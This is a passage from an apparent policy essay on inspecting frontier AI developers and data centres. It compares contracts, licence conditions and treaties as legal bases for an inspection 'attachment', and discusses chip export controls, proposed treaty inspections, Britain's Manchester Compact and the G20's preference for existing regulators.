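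Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had already argued that chips could be that ingredient. Many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use nuclear good under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the supply chain is concentrated, but point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling and think Chinese companies could catch up in time.

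Most of this dispute is about stopping the spread of a technology, which an attachment does not try to do. An attachment needs only a known company or building and a rule that someone has to check. The bodies that Horowitz and Kahn prefer could use the same kind of document. The generality they point to still limits its value, because once a developer releases weights for anyone to download, there are far too many users for each to have an attachment.

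In 2023, Ian Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* raised the political objection that States take collective action only after they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. Belfield replied that governments can start work before they agree, because tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger. Concern has grown since then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. But their governments have not yet agreed on a treaty.

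The most serious remaining gap is that an attachment needs a main agreement or a law above it. A facility attachment can be short because the safeguards agreement already obliges the State to accept inspections. Without such a duty, clauses 1 to 11 would be an ordinary contract, and Larkfield could decline to renew it. In Baker's history of nuclear inspection, all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones, which is somewhat encouraging. Inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all the nuclear facilities in a country, and the Americans and Soviets allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest first law could therefore be useful even if it covered only a few developers.

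### Contract, licence or treaty

The same attachment could get its force from three sources:

| | Contract | Licence condition | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | The developer, the evaluator and any separate data-centre owner | The company, if it wants the licence | Each State that joins |
| Consequence of refusing inspectors | A lawsuit, or a critical public statement | A fine or loss of the licence | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions or loss of access to chips |
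| Who can end it | The parties, on the terms they agreed | The regulator or the legislature | A State that withdraws |
| Reach abroad | Any site whose owner agrees | Mostly the country's own territory and exports | Every member State |

A contract is the quickest to arrange, and evaluators already use contracts. However, Larkfield cannot waive Tern's rights, so its evaluators would have no access to the halls unless Tern also signed or the lease required it to admit them. A developer that accepts strict terms by contract also has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. In its account of the employees' letter, Fortune reports that the developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time.

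A licence condition can impose the same rules on all the companies in a country, as long as they need something the government controls. Export licences for chips are an existing example. The ordinary record-keeping rules of the US Bureau of Industry and Security do not require inventory logs, but foreign data centres that qualify as "validated end users" must keep them and report twice a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests extending the inventory requirement. The bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, so the paper recommends that accredited private auditors do part of the work, although no accreditation system exists. Belfield would attach broader conditions, and allow only developers that accept oversight to accumulate enough chips for the largest training runs.

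Britain has no licence of this kind. The government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under security rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, the same period as in clause 9. The bill covers attacks on data centres but not the models that customers train there.

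Only a treaty could give inspectors a right to enter data centres in several countries, and most proposed treaties include that right. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight papers on AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, and six included *challenge inspections*, which one State can demand if it suspects another of a violation.

The proposals differ on who would send the inspectors. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China, and would also support each country's own efforts to verify what the other is doing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who examined 33 arms control treaties, recommend a new organisation for AI. They found that in bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors far more often. Their proposal would also let unusual readings from computing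 equipment trigger an inspection automatically, whereas states have hesitated to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally.

Belfield describes a slower route, with trial inspections of data centres as the last of five phases. Government institutes would first test models, cooperate with each other, agree on standards and monitor compliance remotely. Inspectors would then visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. This would reveal few trade secrets. One reason Belfield gives for this caution is that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing secrets. Belfield thinks the first members would probably be the United States and its allies, without China.

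Governments do not seem ready for a binding text. Chatham House (2026) calls binding and enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" under present conditions. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate itself. The institute thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. Clause 6 would therefore be the hardest part of the draft to put into a treaty. A first agreement might include only the chip inventory and the hashes, which disclose much less. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis.

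The main current intergovernmental initiative is Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact aims to ensure that humans control AI, that there is openness about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and that the public is confident AI is a force for good. The announcement does not say which records the experts could see, whether they could enter a data centre, or what would happen if a developer refused.

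The G20 may resist a new inspectorate. In September 2026 all its members backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Attachments would still be possible, because an existing national regulator could negotiate them and follow a common model.

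Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A blank template for an attachment would fit well among them. Governments could discuss its headings before agreeing on a treaty, and a developer and an evaluator could try it out under a contract.
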